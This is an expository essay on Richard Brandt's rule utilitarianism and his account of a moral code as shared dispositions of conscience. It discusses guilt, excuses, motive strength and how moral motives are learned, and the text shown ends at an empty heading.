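# Brandt's ideal moral code as taught dispositions of conscience

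## Rule utilitarianism and Brandt's question

Richard B. Brandt (1910–1997) was an American moral philosopher who developed rule utilitarianism, the theory that an act is wrong if it breaks the rules that would do the most good in a society. He revised the theory for almost forty years, and by the end he wrote about a moral code instead of rules. He used "code" to mean motives and feelings that most adults in a society share. The best code, on this view, is the one that would produce the most welfare after subtracting the burden on people of teaching it and living with it.

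Utilitarianism, the wider family the theory belongs to, goes back to Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill. Utilitarians assess acts, practices and institutions by the overall balance of benefit over harm. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003) explains, they give a benefit to one person the same weight as an equal benefit to anyone else, and add everything up. Bentham and Mill took benefit and harm to be pleasure and pain. Others count the fulfillment of desires, or a list of goods such as friendship and knowledge. Since nobody can foresee all the results of an act, many modern versions use expected utility, which means multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the products.

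### Judging acts and judging rules

*Rule-Utilitarianism* (Simões, 2009) retells an example from Brandt. A householder promises a boy some money for mowing the lawn. The boy finishes and asks for his pay, but the same money would do more good if it went to Unicef. Brandt pointed out that this doesn't by itself oblige a utilitarian to send it there, because the indirect effects of breaking the promise count too. The householder would lose the neighbors' trust, and the boy would lose some of his faith in what people tell him.

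Critics responded with cases in which nobody would know that a promise had been broken. In one, which Simões takes from the Australian philosopher J. J. C. Smart, a man dying on a desert island makes his only companion promise to give his fortune to a jockey club. Back home, the survivor could give it to a hospital instead without anyone ever knowing. The lawn case can be changed in the same way. Suppose the boy has forgotten that anyone mentioned money, his family is moving abroad in the morning, and no one else heard the promise. Suppose also, using invented numbers, that paying him is certain to do 10 units of good, while the donation has a 60 percent chance of doing 20 units of good and a 40 percent chance of going astray and doing 2.5 units of harm. The donation's expected value is then (0.6 × 20) − (0.4 × 2.5) = 11. Hooker works a similar sum in *Acts or rules?* and warns that such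 precision is quite unrealistic. The example requires only that breaking the promise does slightly more good, with everything counted.

An act utilitarian judges the householder's act by comparing its expected results with those of the alternatives. Sending the money to Unicef would do eleven units of good and paying would do ten, so the householder ought to send it to Unicef. A rule utilitarian first compares codes of rules, then asks what the best code permits. Suppose people generally accepted a code that let them break a promise whenever they could do so in secret and do a little more good. Nobody would then have much reason to rely on a promise that the other person could break unseen. The damage to promising would outweigh the small gains, so the better code requires the householder to pay, and not paying is wrong even when it would do one unit more good.

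The idea behind rule utilitarianism dates back at least to 1712, when George Berkeley argued that moral rules should be framed for the public good and that people should act according to those rules. Brandt introduced the names "act utilitarianism" and "rule utilitarianism" in 1959.

Most people would side with the rule utilitarian about the lawn, but they become less confident as the stakes rise. The theory can accommodate this. In *Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism*, Hooker argues that the best code would include a rule to break other rules when necessary to prevent a disaster, such as taking someone's car to reach a failing nuclear plant in time. That rule does not help the householder, since a difference of one unit cannot separate a disaster from an acceptable result. Critics reply that sufficiently refined rules would make an exception for the lawn too, so rule and act utilitarianism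 would require the same acts. The force of this reply, known as the collapse objection, depends on what one takes a code to be.

### A criterion of rightness and a way of deciding

Almost no act utilitarians think people should calculate the consequences of every choice. They offer a criterion of rightness, an account of what makes an act right, and separate it from the decision procedure people should use to choose what to do. Hooker gives several reasons why constant calculation would do less good than following ordinary rules. People often lack the information they need, and gathering it can take more effort than the decision warrants. They also make mistakes, usually in their own favor. If people knew that everyone else was calculating, they would find it hard to trust one another, since anyone might talk himself into stealing or breaking a promise. And people who were reliably impartial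 in every decision would have to give up the special concern for friends and family that much of human happiness depends on. Peter Singer and David Lewis disputed the point about trust, arguing that trust would survive among act utilitarians.

Act and rule utilitarians would both bring up the householder to pay what he promised without a second thought, but they disagree about whether paying is permissible. By the act utilitarian's criterion it is not, because he passed up the extra unit of good, even though he followed the procedure that act utilitarians recommend. Hooker imagines the agent reasonably asking which of the two instructions he should have followed. An act utilitarian can answer that a good procedure sometimes picks the wrong act, much as a good medical test sometimes gives a wrong result. That answer is consistent, but it leaves open whether the householder should feel guilty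 about paying or about not paying.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists guilt and blame as a third part of any such theory, after what is wrong and how to decide. Some consequentialists assess blame by its results, like any other act, so it could be right to blame the householder for doing exactly what the theory required. A full rule utilitarian settles all three matters by rules chosen for their consequences. Brandt's theory is of this kind, and guilt became a larger part of it as he developed it.

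### Brandt's formulations

Brandt came from Ohio, took degrees at Denison and Cambridge, and finished a doctorate at Yale in 1936. According to Hooker's obituary, *Richard B. Brandt*, he taught at Swarthmore College from 1937 to 1964 and then at the University of Michigan until 1981. His students included David Lewis, Gilbert Harman and Allan Gibbard. His lasting interest in empirical psychology, unusual among moral philosophers of his generation, shaped his theory. Moore records in *The Utilitarian Ethics of R. B. Brandt* (1993) that Brandt persistently complained that act utilitarianism makes unbearable demands on people and cannot account for the personal nature of morality.

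His textbook *Ethical Theory* (1959) contains his first version. Like other early rule utilitarians, he ranked rules by the good that would result if people complied with them. But a rule can also affect people in other ways. If the boy knows that his employer would feel bound to pay, he benefits by mowing the lawn without worry, even if the employer is never tempted to cheat. Hooker considers the rule "maximize the good, impartially considered". To comply with it every time, people might have to become so impartial that they cared only weakly about anyone, and a list of their acts would not show that loss. For reasons like these, rule utilitarians began to rank rules by the results of people accepting them, which include both the effects of compliance and any other effects of having accepted the rule.

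Brandt made that move in "Toward a Credible Form of Utilitarianism" (1963), though his stated worry was a little different. He thought a test based on everyone's adopting the best rules was somewhat utopian, because real people cannot draw very fine distinctions and people of ordinary conscientiousness bend a rule when it suits them. So he asked instead what would happen if everyone recognized the rules, that is, believed that they state moral requirements. In the new version, an act is right if it conforms to the "learnable set of rules" that would produce the most intrinsic value if all actual people recognized it as binding at about the time of the act, except where it conflicted with their firmly settled moral convictions.

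The requirement that the code be learnable limits how many rules it can have and how detailed they can be. "Keep your promises unless a breach would do one more unit of good" is easy to write down, but it is doubtful that ordinary people could learn to apply it. Those who did would tend to conclude that a breach would do more good whenever they were short of money. The clause about settled convictions seems to be a mistake. It was meant to make the theory more credible by starting from people as they are, but, as Simões objects, it lets immoral convictions into the code as long as people hold them firmly enough. In a society firmly convinced that promises to children do not count, the boy could go unpaid. Brandt's short formula of 1988 has no such clause.

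The 1963 paper also deals with conflicts between rules. Suppose the householder, on his way to pay the boy, finds someone badly hurt in the road. Brandt saw that the code could not settle such cases by including the rule utilitarian principle itself, because that principle refers to the code, and including it would create an infinite regress. He proposed that when the code does not state an answer, one should do whatever a person would feel obligated to do if they had been carefully taught the other rules, had the facts vividly in mind, and were influenced only by interests that come from learning the code.

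Brandt also considered the burden of teaching and learning a moral code, along with the results of people accepting it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this point to the 1963 paper and to "Some Merits of One Form of Rule-Utilitarianism" (1967), and also finds it in his later writings. A demanding code might do great good once everyone accepted it, but still be a poor choice because of the burden of instilling it.

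*A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), which grew out of Brandt's John Locke Lectures at Oxford in 1974, addresses a skeptic who grants that some code would maximize welfare but asks why that should matter to anyone. Langan (1980), in *Recent Philosophical Work in Moral Theory*, summarizes the book as an answer to two questions: what it is rational for a person to do and to want, and what moral system it would be rational for that person to support for his society. A desire counts as rational if it would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts, which Brandt called cognitive psychotherapy. The justified code is the one that people with such desires would support. Brandt chose this approach over analyzing moral language or appealing to moral intuitions, which he distrusted as products of a particular culture. In the lawn example, the question becomes whether informed people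 would want those around them to feel bound by a promise that nobody else remembers.

Brandt then argued that a perfectly benevolent rational person would support the system with the greatest expectable happiness, after allowing for lost freedom, "the unpleasant pangs of guilt" and the effort of moral education. Piper, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self*, objects that this is a tautology, because someone who wants to maximize happiness will choose the system that maximizes it, so Brandt has assumed the values he set out to justify. Her objection to that inference looks correct, and Brandt himself called the inference obvious, but it does less damage to the rest of the book. Langan notes that Brandt thought he could justify the core of morality, roughly the protections of the criminal law, even to rational people who were selfish. Benevolence extends the protection to those who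 can neither help nor harm the code's supporters, such as future generations. Piper's objection therefore bears on how many people have reason to support the welfare-maximizing code, but it does not show that some other code would produce more welfare.

Hooker, who developed rule consequentialism after Brandt, fills the same gap differently. He argues that the theory does better than its rivals at fitting our firmest moral convictions and giving them an impartial justification. Brandt kept to his own approach. *The science of man and wide reflective equilibrium* (Brandt, 1990) sets John Rawls's method of bringing principles and convictions into balance beside the question of what moral system people would want if they were fully rational and expected to spend a lifetime under it.

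The later restatements change less. In the 1988 paper, as Carson reports in *Brandt on Utilitarianism and the Foundations of Ethics*, an act is right if the moral code that is optimal for the agent's society would permit it. Brandt now called his view an "indirect optimific theory" because he judged acts through the consequences of the rules that permit or require them. Moore finds him very clear that the cost of maintaining a code counts, and thinks he probably meant to include the cost of establishing it from where people now stand. On that reading, a society's present convictions still matter because changing them is part of the cost of a new code, whereas in 1963 they could rule a code out. *Morality, Utilitarianism, and Rights* (1992) collected the essays, and *Facts, Values, and Morality* (1996), published the year before he died, returns to the costs of teaching.

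### What is the instrument?

Langan divides moral theorists by what they take morality to be. Some think it is a law that reason discovers, while others think it is something people build to achieve what they want. Brandt belongs to the second group. In *Is Ethics a Science?*, Brandt (1980) wrote that "a moral code is an instrument of social control or guidance" and compared it to the legal system. On his view, people should judge a moral code by whether informed and rational persons would support it.

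Anyone who judges morality as a social instrument has to say what exactly is being judged. A legal system has identifiable statutes and courts, but it is harder to say what corresponds to them in the case of the lawn. It could be the sentence "keep your promises", which is easy to write down but does not by itself get anyone paid. It could be the pattern of promises kept, but that leaves out the boy's easy mind and the householder's guilt if he cheats. It could also be a belief about what morality requires, or whatever makes the householder reluctant to keep the money when no one is looking. These differ in their effects and in the burdens they impose, so a code that is best when judged as one of them may not be best when judged as another.

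## What it is for a society to have a moral code

Brandt chose the householder's reluctance and the feelings that go with it. In *Moral Philosophy and the Analysis of Language* (1963), he asked which rules an informed person with normal concern for others would want to see "written in the consciences of men" or in their laws. He spent much of the next two decades working out what it is for a rule to be in someone's conscience.

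According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conscience*, people have used the word "conscience" for the awareness of one's own moral principles, for the urge to act on them, and for the judgment one passes on oneself afterward. The entry compares conscience to an empty box that can hold any moral content. A doctor's conscience may forbid her to perform abortions, while a colleague's requires him to provide them. Brandt's account centers on the urge and the self-judgment, and it also allows for any moral content. It describes what it is to have a moral code, good or bad, and the comparison between codes comes later.

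### The definition

Trianosky (1978), in *Rule-Utilitarianism and the Slippery Slope*, sets out the definition, which he takes from Brandt's 1974 lectures at Oxford and a 1969 paper on excuses. A person accepts a moral code only if the following hold:

- He has a motive to bring about what the code recommends and to avoid what it forbids.
- If he knows that he has done something he has this kind of motive not to do, and does not believe he has an excuse, he feels uncomfortable, or in some cases guilty. The feeling is roughly as strong as the motive.
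- Normally it disturbs him when anyone else does such a thing, sometimes enough to make him criticize or blame them.

The person must want to do the thing for its own sake, which Brandt called having an intrinsic motivation. The householder may want to pay because he likes being well thought of, but that reason disappears once the boy has forgotten the promise and is about to move abroad. If the householder still wants to keep the promise, his motivation is intrinsic. A man who wants to keep it only so that he can sleep well does not quite have an intrinsic motivation.

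The clause about guilt ties a feeling to the strength of a motive, so an observer has some way to check what people say about themselves. Someone who professes to loathe lying but shrugs off his own lies probably has no great aversion to it. The clause applies only when the person knows what he did, so a householder who has honestly lost track of the date can feel nothing and still have a sound conscience. Trianosky's wording is also deliberately loose about the feeling, requiring only discomfort. Harcourt (2023), in *Shame, Guilt, and the "Morality System"*, discusses the possibility that people might regulate their conduct by an emotion that is not clearly either guilt or shame, and notes that the Greek word *aidos* only partly overlaps with the modern idea of shame. Such people could still satisfy Trianosky's wording.

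None of the clauses concerns how often a person does what the code requires. Trianosky contrasts this with a more standard analysis, on which accepting a rule means following it most of the time. For Brandt, following the rule is an effect of accepting it, and other causes can produce the same effect. A shopkeeper who never cheats because the inspector comes every week complies with the rule against cheating without accepting it. A householder who gives in once and feels wretched about it accepts the rule despite having broken it. However, Trianosky thinks that accepting a code must at least involve motives strong enough to determine fairly often what a person does, and it would be odd to say that someone has a conscience if it has never changed what he did.

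Trianosky writes "only if", so the definition states only necessary conditions. Brandt's 1979 book describes further features. People who share a moral code believe that the conduct it governs is important. They admire or esteem those who do more than it requires, such as a neighbor who drives two hours to return a small overpayment. They have special terms, like "wrong" and "duty", to express these attitudes. They also believe that the attitudes, including their own guilt, are justified.

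The belief in justification has lasted best in later accounts. Smith reports in *Measuring the Consequences of Rules* that, for Hooker, a person who has "internalized" a code is disposed to comply, to encourage others to comply, to feel guilt or shame and to resent violations, and believes these dispositions are justified. Special moral terms seem less important. In his 1963 lecture Brandt argued that people use moral words with quite different meanings. A religious person may mean by "wrong" that God forbids something, and an unruly schoolboy that it will get him into trouble with his father or the police. If they both hate stealing for its own sake, feel guilty about it and object when others do it, they share that part of a code whatever they mean by "wrong".

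Brandt defined morality mainly by wants and attitudes, which was unusual at the time. Langan observes that most philosophers between 1965 and 1975 looked elsewhere for what is distinctive about morality, often to its formal properties. R. M. Hare, for example, held that a person's moral judgments are those he would apply to everyone and that override all his other judgments. Langan thinks Brandt's concept is more useful for social science research. An anthropologist can find out whether people feel bad after lying to strangers without first determining whether they treat the judgment against lying as overriding.

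### From one conscience to a society's code

A society has a moral code, in Brandt's sense, to the extent that most of its adults share these dispositions. He did not expect everyone to accept the code or to agree on every principle. Similarly, a town can be French-speaking even though some residents speak only Portuguese and no two have the same vocabulary.

Suppose a town has 1,000 adults, and 940 of them have an intrinsic aversion to breaking promises, feel guilty when they break one, and disapprove of others who do. Suppose 900 have the same attitudes toward theft, and 250, nearly all members of one congregation, have them toward working on the Sabbath. The rules against breaking promises and stealing are then part of the town's code, while the Sabbath rule is part of the congregation's. Hooker (1986), in *Why Should I Be Moral?*, quotes Henry Sidgwick's remark that the code enforced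 by public opinion differs "in different classes, professions, social circles" of the same community. In a large and divided society, the shared part of the code may be rather small.

A description of a society's moral code must include how widely its aversions are shared, as well as their average strength. Everyone in one town might have a moderate aversion to breaking promises, while in another town half the people have a very strong aversion and the rest have none. The average could be the same in both. But in the second town, anyone accepting a promise would need to find out which half the promiser belonged to, and it is doubtful that the town has a rule about promises at all.

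Hooker sets the required share of adults at 90 percent when he compares possible codes. Michael Ridge, another rule utilitarian, objects that any exact figure is arbitrary. His objection matters when the ranking of two codes depends on the figure, but it matters much less when the question is only whether a society has a certain code, because "most adults" is precise enough for that purpose.

What people say in public is an uncertain guide to their society's moral code. Hooker imagines a society in which almost everyone privately believes, but never admits, that they sometimes have better reason to disobey the accepted morality than to obey it. We can also imagine a society in which nobody cares about the rules at all, but each person obeys them, and scolds those who don't, because he supposes that his neighbors care. From outside, this society would look much like the town with the promise-keepers.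 It would have rules and what Hooker calls external sanctions, such as distrust and ostracism. But by Brandt's definition it would have no moral code, and the difference would show whenever people were sure of not being seen.

### Strength of motive as weight

Langan notes that Brandt expected the best code to contain distinct principles that can conflict, and that he thought single-principle systems such as egoism and act utilitarianism too hard to apply. To resolve these conflicts, Brandt didn't need to rank the rules so that a higher one always overrides a lower one, because the motives that make up a code already have strengths.

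Suppose the householder's aversion to breaking a promise of this size has a strength of 4, and his aversion to leaving a badly hurt stranger without help has a strength of 30. If he finds such a stranger on his way to pay the boy, he stops, even though the boy's family will have left by the time he gets there. If the stranger has only sprained a wrist and a friend is already coming, the aversion to leaving falls to 2, and he walks on and pays. A fixed ranking of aid and promises would get one of these cases wrong, whichever came first.

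Motives on the same side can also combine. A stranger with a flat tire might call up a motive of 6, enough to outweigh the promise. If the boy's family needs the money for medicine that evening, though, a motive of 5 against letting them go without joins the 4 for keeping the promise, and together they outweigh the 6. (Real motives may not add up so neatly, but something like this happens when several modest considerations overcome one large one.)

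The idea resembles a better-known view of W. D. Ross, who held that people have several prima facie duties. As Carson explains in *Brandt on Utilitarianism and the Foundations of Ethics*, a prima facie duty not to lie is one's actual duty unless a more important duty conflicts with it. Ross thought that no formula could state which duty is more important in a given case, and left this to judgment. Brandt could say what "more important" means within a code. The rule about aid is weightier than the rule about promises if people who have the code are more averse to breaking the rule about aid and would feel worse if they did. For Brandt, whether the rule deserves that weight depends on the consequences of people having motives of that strength.

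Two people can therefore recite the same rules and have different consciences. The householder's neighbor also believes in keeping promises and helping the injured, but for him the first has a strength of 30 and the second a strength of 4. He steps around the injured man in the road to pay a small debt on time. Neither a written list of their rules nor a week in which the rules never conflicted would reveal the difference.

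Moral motives also compete with desires that have nothing to do with morality. In an ordinary month the householder's wish to keep the money has a strength of 3, so he pays. In a bad month it rises to 6, and he keeps the money. His code doesn't permit this just because the wish was stronger, since Brandt's 1963 test for conflicts between rules counts only the interests a person has through learning the code, and wanting the money for himself isn't one of them. The strengths of his moral motives therefore determine what the code requires, even though all his desires affect what he does.

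This makes the strength of each motive part of the code. A society could have the right rules and still have a bad code, if people cared too little about cruelty or too much about insults. The strengths can't be very finely adjusted, because they attach to kinds of act. An aversion to breaking promises that is about right for most promises will be too strong for some and too weak for others. The legal scholars Kaplow and Shavell include this limit in their economic model of guilt and virtue, in which nobody can tailor these feelings to every conceivable type of act.

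### Excuses

The clause about guilt has an exception for people who believe they have an excuse. Excusing someone is different from saying he did nothing wrong. Kelly (2018), in *What Is an Excuse?*, separates the judgment that an act is wrong from the judgment that the agent is to blame for it, and asks what it means when only the first is true.

In his 1963 lecture, Brandt complained that English makes it easy to confuse judging an act with blaming the person who did it. "It would be wrong to do that" usually means that sound moral principles forbid the act. "It was wrong of him to do that" condemns a person for something he would not have done "but for a defect of character." Brandt's example of the confusion is the argument that a man does not act wrongly if he sincerely thinks he is doing his duty, so anyone who follows his sense of duty does the right thing. The premise is plausible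 as a claim about blame, but the conclusion is about the act.

Brandt developed the point in "A Utilitarian Theory of Excuses" (1969). Roughly, an agent is to blame for a wrong act when it shows that his moral motivation is weaker than it should be, and he has an excuse when it does not. If the householder fails to pay because he is unconscious in a hospital, or because his wife told him that she had already paid, his failure shows nothing bad about his motives. Forgetting excuses him if someone who cared properly about the promise might also have forgotten, but not if he forgot because he didn't think the boy's pay was worth writing down.

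How strong an excuse must be depends on how strong the code requires people's motives to be. In the last example, a wish of strength 6 overcame the householder's aversion of strength 4 in the bad month. If the code requires an aversion of only 4, he has an excuse, and so does everyone else who is short of money. Few people could rely on promises under such a code. A better code would require a stronger aversion, perhaps 10, and the householder would then be to blame because his is too weak. But suppose a robber takes the money at gunpoint, and the wish to stay alive has a strength of 50. Even someone with an aversion of 10 would hand the money over, so the householder has an excuse, because his failure to pay doesn't show that his motivation is too weak.

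A utilitarian has a reason to excuse people in this way. In his 1980 address, Brandt argued that rational people would want others to feel guilty about assault, theft or deception because the guilt "will improve their future motivation". If a person's motivation was already good enough, there is little to improve, and the guilt is mostly wasted pain. In 1963 he had similarly suggested that asking whether someone is blameworthy is much like asking what attitude it would be rational for people to adopt toward those who break good rules.

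This justification depends on the facts, which some will find uncomfortable. If people blamed themselves for every harm they caused, with no excuses, they might take more care, and the extra care might be worth the suffering. Brandt can't rule this out in advance. He can only say it is unlikely, since guilt that people can't avoid by trying harder gives them little guidance about what to do. The account is also harsh toward anyone with a bad upbringing. A man whose parents never taught him to care about promises did not choose this defect, but a wrong act that results from it still has no excuse. Someone who thinks blame has to be deserved will regard this as unfair, but for Brandt the question was whether blaming people like this man does enough good.

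People also feel guilty when they know they have an excuse. Greenspan (1992), in *Subjective Guilt and Responsibility*, discusses a driver who feels guilty about the death of a child in an accident he could not have avoided. This does not contradict the definition, which covers only how a person feels when he thinks he has no excuse. But it does suggest that guilt is less sensitive to excuses than it should be under the theory of excuses. A code that relies on guilt will probably cause some guilt in people who have done nothing to deserve it, and that suffering counts against the code.

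### Law, etiquette, creeds and aversions

Law also guides what people do, but by different means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Morality* (2002) distinguishes law by its explicit written rules, its penalties, and the officials who interpret the rules and apply the penalties. A moral code needs none of these. A parliament can end a legal duty by repealing a law, but it can't end people's guilt that way. A moral code also applies in the lawn example, even though no court is likely to hear about a promise that only the householder remembers.

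Etiquette is harder to separate from a moral code. Thomas Hobbes used the phrase "small morals" for such matters as how a man should greet another or pick his teeth in company. Rules of etiquette do create motives, and people who break them often feel embarrassed and attract disapproval. But people usually don't believe the conduct is important or feel serious guilt about it. These differences are matters of degree. In a society where people felt deep guilt about using the wrong fork, and thought they were right to feel it, the rule about forks would be part of the moral code. The rule's apparent absurdity would be a reason to criticize the code, but criticizing it as a moral code assumes that it is one.

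In 1986, Hooker surveyed attempts to define morality by its content or purpose and reported that he knew of no abstract statement that covers every system we recognize as a morality. Brandt's definition avoids this problem because it does not restrict a moral code's content. His 1980 examples of needless guilt include guilt about enjoying oneself on the Sabbath and about smoking marijuana, if it is harmless. He thought rational people would not want a moral code that produces such guilt, though many people have had one.

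A creed can be excellent without being part of a society's moral code. Imagine a congregation that recites every week that it is wrong to turn away a stranger. If none of its members feels any reluctance to turn one away, or thinks worse of himself or others for doing so, the rule is part of their liturgy but not their moral code. If the same people can't bring themselves to speak ill of the dead, and are shocked by anyone who does, then the rule against doing so is in their code even if nobody has ever written it down.

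One of the tasks Brandt listed for moral philosophy was to explain how thinking something wrong differs from having a "straight aversion" to it. A man who can't stand the smell of fish avoids it for its own sake, and his aversion may be stronger than any of his moral motives. On the definition, it is still non-moral because he doesn't feel guilty after walking past the fish market and doesn't object to other people eating fish.

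The distinction can apply within a person's response to a single act. In *Conscience and Conscientious Action*, Broad (1940) describes a friend who does him a favor at someone else's expense because the friend likes him better. Broad will tend to be pleased by the act as a sign of affection but disapprove of it as unfair. So when Brandt speaks of disapproval of a kind of act, the disapproval must be a response to the act as one of that kind. Someone who is outraged when people break promises to him but unmoved when they break promises to others dislikes losing out, and doesn't yet disapprove of breaking promises.

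### The psychopath, Huckleberry Finn and the lapsed believer

Psychopaths are a good test of whether a moral code could consist of beliefs. They persistently act without regard to what they consider right or wrong, yet the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites research suggesting that their moral beliefs are often normal. On one account, the link between those beliefs and feelings of guilt or remorse is broken. Suppose a psychopath could state every rule of his society, apply it correctly to new cases, and explain why it exists. By Brandt's definition, he still would not accept the code, because he has no intrinsic motive to follow it and feels nothing when he breaks it.

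This seems right, given what Brandt wanted the definition for. The boy gains nothing from the psychopath's ability to explain why promises matter unless it affects whether the boy gets paid. A psychopath may pay for prudent reasons, perhaps for years, but he will stop when those reasons no longer apply, as in the case of the forgotten promise. One might object that he still has moral knowledge, which many philosophers regard as part of conscience. Brandt could accept this and reply that a town full of such people would still have no moral code.

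In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps his friend Jim escape from slavery and feels guilty because he believes he has robbed Jim's owner. His guilt comes from principles he absorbed from the people around him, while his feelings for Jim support what he did. The definition fits his guilty side well, since he has an aversion to helping slaves escape, acts against it, and feels bad because he doesn't think he has an excuse. Fortunately, his affection for Jim was stronger than his conscience. Brandt could agree that Huck did right, since a code that made people feel guilty about helping slaves escape would hardly be the best one for any society.

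It is harder to say whether Huck's loyalty to Jim also belongs to his conscience. He wants to protect Jim for Jim's own sake, and Twain has him reflect that he would have felt just as bad if he had turned Jim in, which looks like the discomfort in Brandt's second clause. On the three clauses alone, Huck might have two opposed rules in his conscience, and the novel would be about a conflict between them. The features added in the 1979 book favor the usual reading. Huck believes his guilt about the owner is justified, and he sides with her when he uses words like "right" and "wrong". He has no such belief about his loyalty, which he takes for a weakness. The added features therefore help distinguish his guilt from his loyalty, but they also make the definition depend heavily on what Huck believes about his own feelings, and not just on his motives and emotions.

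The same additions decide the case of someone who feels guilty about breaking a rule he has come to reject. Brandt described a person who can't take time off without discomfort because he once believed, but no longer does, that God and his parents wanted him to avoid idleness. John Rawls denied that such feelings are real guilt when the person does not think he is guilty, but Greenspan argues that guilt feelings don't require that belief. If she is right, the man still meets the clauses about motive and guilt, but he doesn't believe his feelings are justified, and he probably doesn't mind if other people take a holiday.

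It seems best to say that he has part of a conscience about idleness, and that the parts can fade at different speeds. Disapproval of others may fade early, because it is awkward to criticize people for breaking a rule one would not defend, while guilt may take decades. The leftover guilt still spoils the man's holidays and influences what he does, so for Brandt's purposes, anyone adding up the effects of having taught the rule has to include it.

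### Can a moral person be free of guilt?

In "Guilt-Free Morality" (2009), Brandt's former student Gilbert Harman challenged the clause about guilt, arguing that a person can be fully moral without being disposed to feel guilty. By guilt he meant the painful feeling in which people torment or punish themselves over what they did, not the mere belief that one has done wrong, which people sometimes express by saying that they feel guilty.

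A woman who cares about keeping her promises, and nearly always does, might one day break one for a poor reason. She might see that it was wrong, apologize, make up the loss, and take more care from then on, all without suffering over it. She would seem to lack nothing that morality requires. If there can be people like her, then guilt is not essential to having moral standards, and a definition that requires it leaves out some decent people.

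One possible reply is that, in the wording Trianosky reports, a person who accepts the code need only feel "uncomfortable", and the woman presumably regrets what she did. This reply saves the clause but makes it too weak to be much use. People feel some discomfort when they act against almost any strong desire, as a dieter does after a second slice of cake. If that sort of regret is enough, the clause no longer distinguishes a moral commitment from a plain aversion, and only disapproval and the belief in justification are left to distinguish them.

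Brandt could also point out that he was mainly interested in the codes of societies. A society's code depends on what most adults are like, and most adults feel guilty when they have done something they think seriously wrong. A few people who manage without guilt would be no more of a problem than a few people with no conscience at all. This is true, but it doesn't answer Harman's point about individuals. The woman seems to accept her town's code as fully as her neighbors do, so she isn't an exception to it in the way that a psychopath is.

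A better reply is that guilt may serve a purpose. *Rationalizing Indirect Guilt*, which takes up Harman's argument, suggests that the unpleasantness of guilt gives people a motive to avoid wrongdoing and make amends, and that it may help those they have harmed to accept a reconciliation. Brandt similarly remarks that guilt improves future motivation. If most people would care less about their promises without guilt, a society has good reason to want its members to be capable of it, even if a few of them don't need it.

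But this makes guilt a means to something else, and Brandt's own remarks suggest this too. Right after saying that rational people would want others to feel guilty about assault and theft, he added that it would be "even better" for them to be strongly motivated not to do these things. The woman already has that motivation. Neither she nor the psychopath feels guilt, but they differ because she cares about keeping her promises and he does not. So Harman seems to be right about the definition. Motivation is the essential part of a conscience, and guilt usually accompanies it in human beings.

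Brandt could give up the strict clause without losing much. He could say that a moral code consists of intrinsic motivations and whatever feelings normally support them, and let psychologists find out which feelings those are. He would then have to consider guilt-free codes, which the original definition excluded. If people could acquire equally strong motives without becoming prone to guilt, a guilt-free code would do the same good with less suffering, so it would be better by Brandt's own standard. Whether they can depends on how people learn moral motives.

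## How a conscience is taught

Brandt thought people learn moral motives in much the same way that they learn to like coffee or fear dentists. His 1979 book relies heavily on experimental work on conditioning. In *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, a chapter of her book on rationality, Piper describes three processes by which, on his view, people acquire desires and aversions:

- In classical conditioning, a person keeps meeting something neutral together with something naturally pleasant or unpleasant, and comes to respond to the neutral thing in the same way.
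- In direct conditioning, the thought of something he enjoys keeps coming together with something unpleasant, until he shrinks from it.
- In stimulus generalization, a like or dislike spreads to similar things, and spreads more strongly the more similar they are.

Brandt also relied on sympathy, which he thought people have without being taught. He gave at least one example of a child picking up an attitude by watching his parents.

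### Learning not to hurt people

Suppose Sam, a two-year-old boy, hits other children to get their toys. At first he likes the idea of hitting, because it works. But the other child cries, and if Sam has some natural sympathy, he finds the crying unpleasant. After this happens a number of times, the thought of hitting makes him uneasy. This is direct conditioning, and his mother's anger can have the same effect. The unease then spreads to biting and pushing. It spreads less readily to name-calling, which doesn't look much like hitting, so someone will probably have to tell him that names hurt too.

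The unease gives Sam a motive. It can become something like guilt if it comes back afterward, when he sees the bruise and remembers how it got there. Disapproval could develop partly by generalization, since another child's blow looks like his own and causes the same crying. He could also learn it from people he admires. In his 1980 address, Brandt described someone who dislikes a low-prestige occupation because he once heard his parents pity a couple whose child had gone into it. Nothing bad had happened to him in connection with the job. He took over his parents' attitude, as Sam might take over his older sister's horror when she sees someone kick a dog.

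The other child cries nearly every time Sam hits, but Sam's mother gets angry only when she sees it. Sam may therefore learn to hit when she is out of the room. He would then have an aversion to getting caught, like the shopkeeper who is honest because of the inspector. For Brandt's purposes, Sam has to be averse to hurting people, so a parent has good reason to draw his attention to the child he hit.

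### Which parts of the psychology have aged

The idea that conditioning works by repeated pairing was already out of date when Brandt was still revising his theory. In 1988 the psychologist Robert Rescorla, in *Pavlovian Conditioning*, called that description inadequate and said researchers now understood conditioning as learning how events are related. If Sam's mother is just as bad-tempered on days when he hits nobody, her anger won't teach him much about hitting, however often the two coincide. The newer view explains why the crying should teach him more than anger that comes and goes for other reasons.

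The philosopher Norman Daniels complained in 1983 that Brandt's learning theory might be only a fragment of an adequate one, and that Brandt had made little effort to connect it with research on child development. This criticism seems right. Researchers on moral learning now also study Bayesian inference, in which people revise their beliefs in proportion to the evidence, and reinforcement learning, in which they adjust their behavior according to the rewards it brings. Heyes (2019), in *Is morality a gadget?*, describes these as processes that people also use outside morality. A child who can infer a rule from a few examples doesn't need a separate painful experience for each kind of harm.

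Brandt's case for natural sympathy is weaker. According to Piper, he argued that sympathy must be native because it appears in the second year of life, supposedly too early to have been learned. But babies learn a great deal in their first year. Brandt allowed that people might have only a disposition to learn sympathy easily, and Piper objects that this would make any easily learned desire a native one. Her objection is fair as a point about the word "native", but it matters less for teaching, because a parent can appeal to Sam's sympathy whether he was born with it or learned it at fourteen months.

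Later work has not settled how much of conscience is inborn. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Cognitive Science*, the behaviorist B. F. Skinner thought that people could learn to judge almost anything morally right with the right reinforcement. Most researchers now give both biology and culture a role. The article cites a 2007 experiment in which babies watched one puppet help a climber up a hill and another push it down, then tended to reach for the helper. But a later replication by dozens of laboratories found no such preference, so the experiment is now poor evidence for an inborn moral sense.

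### Cognitive psychotherapy

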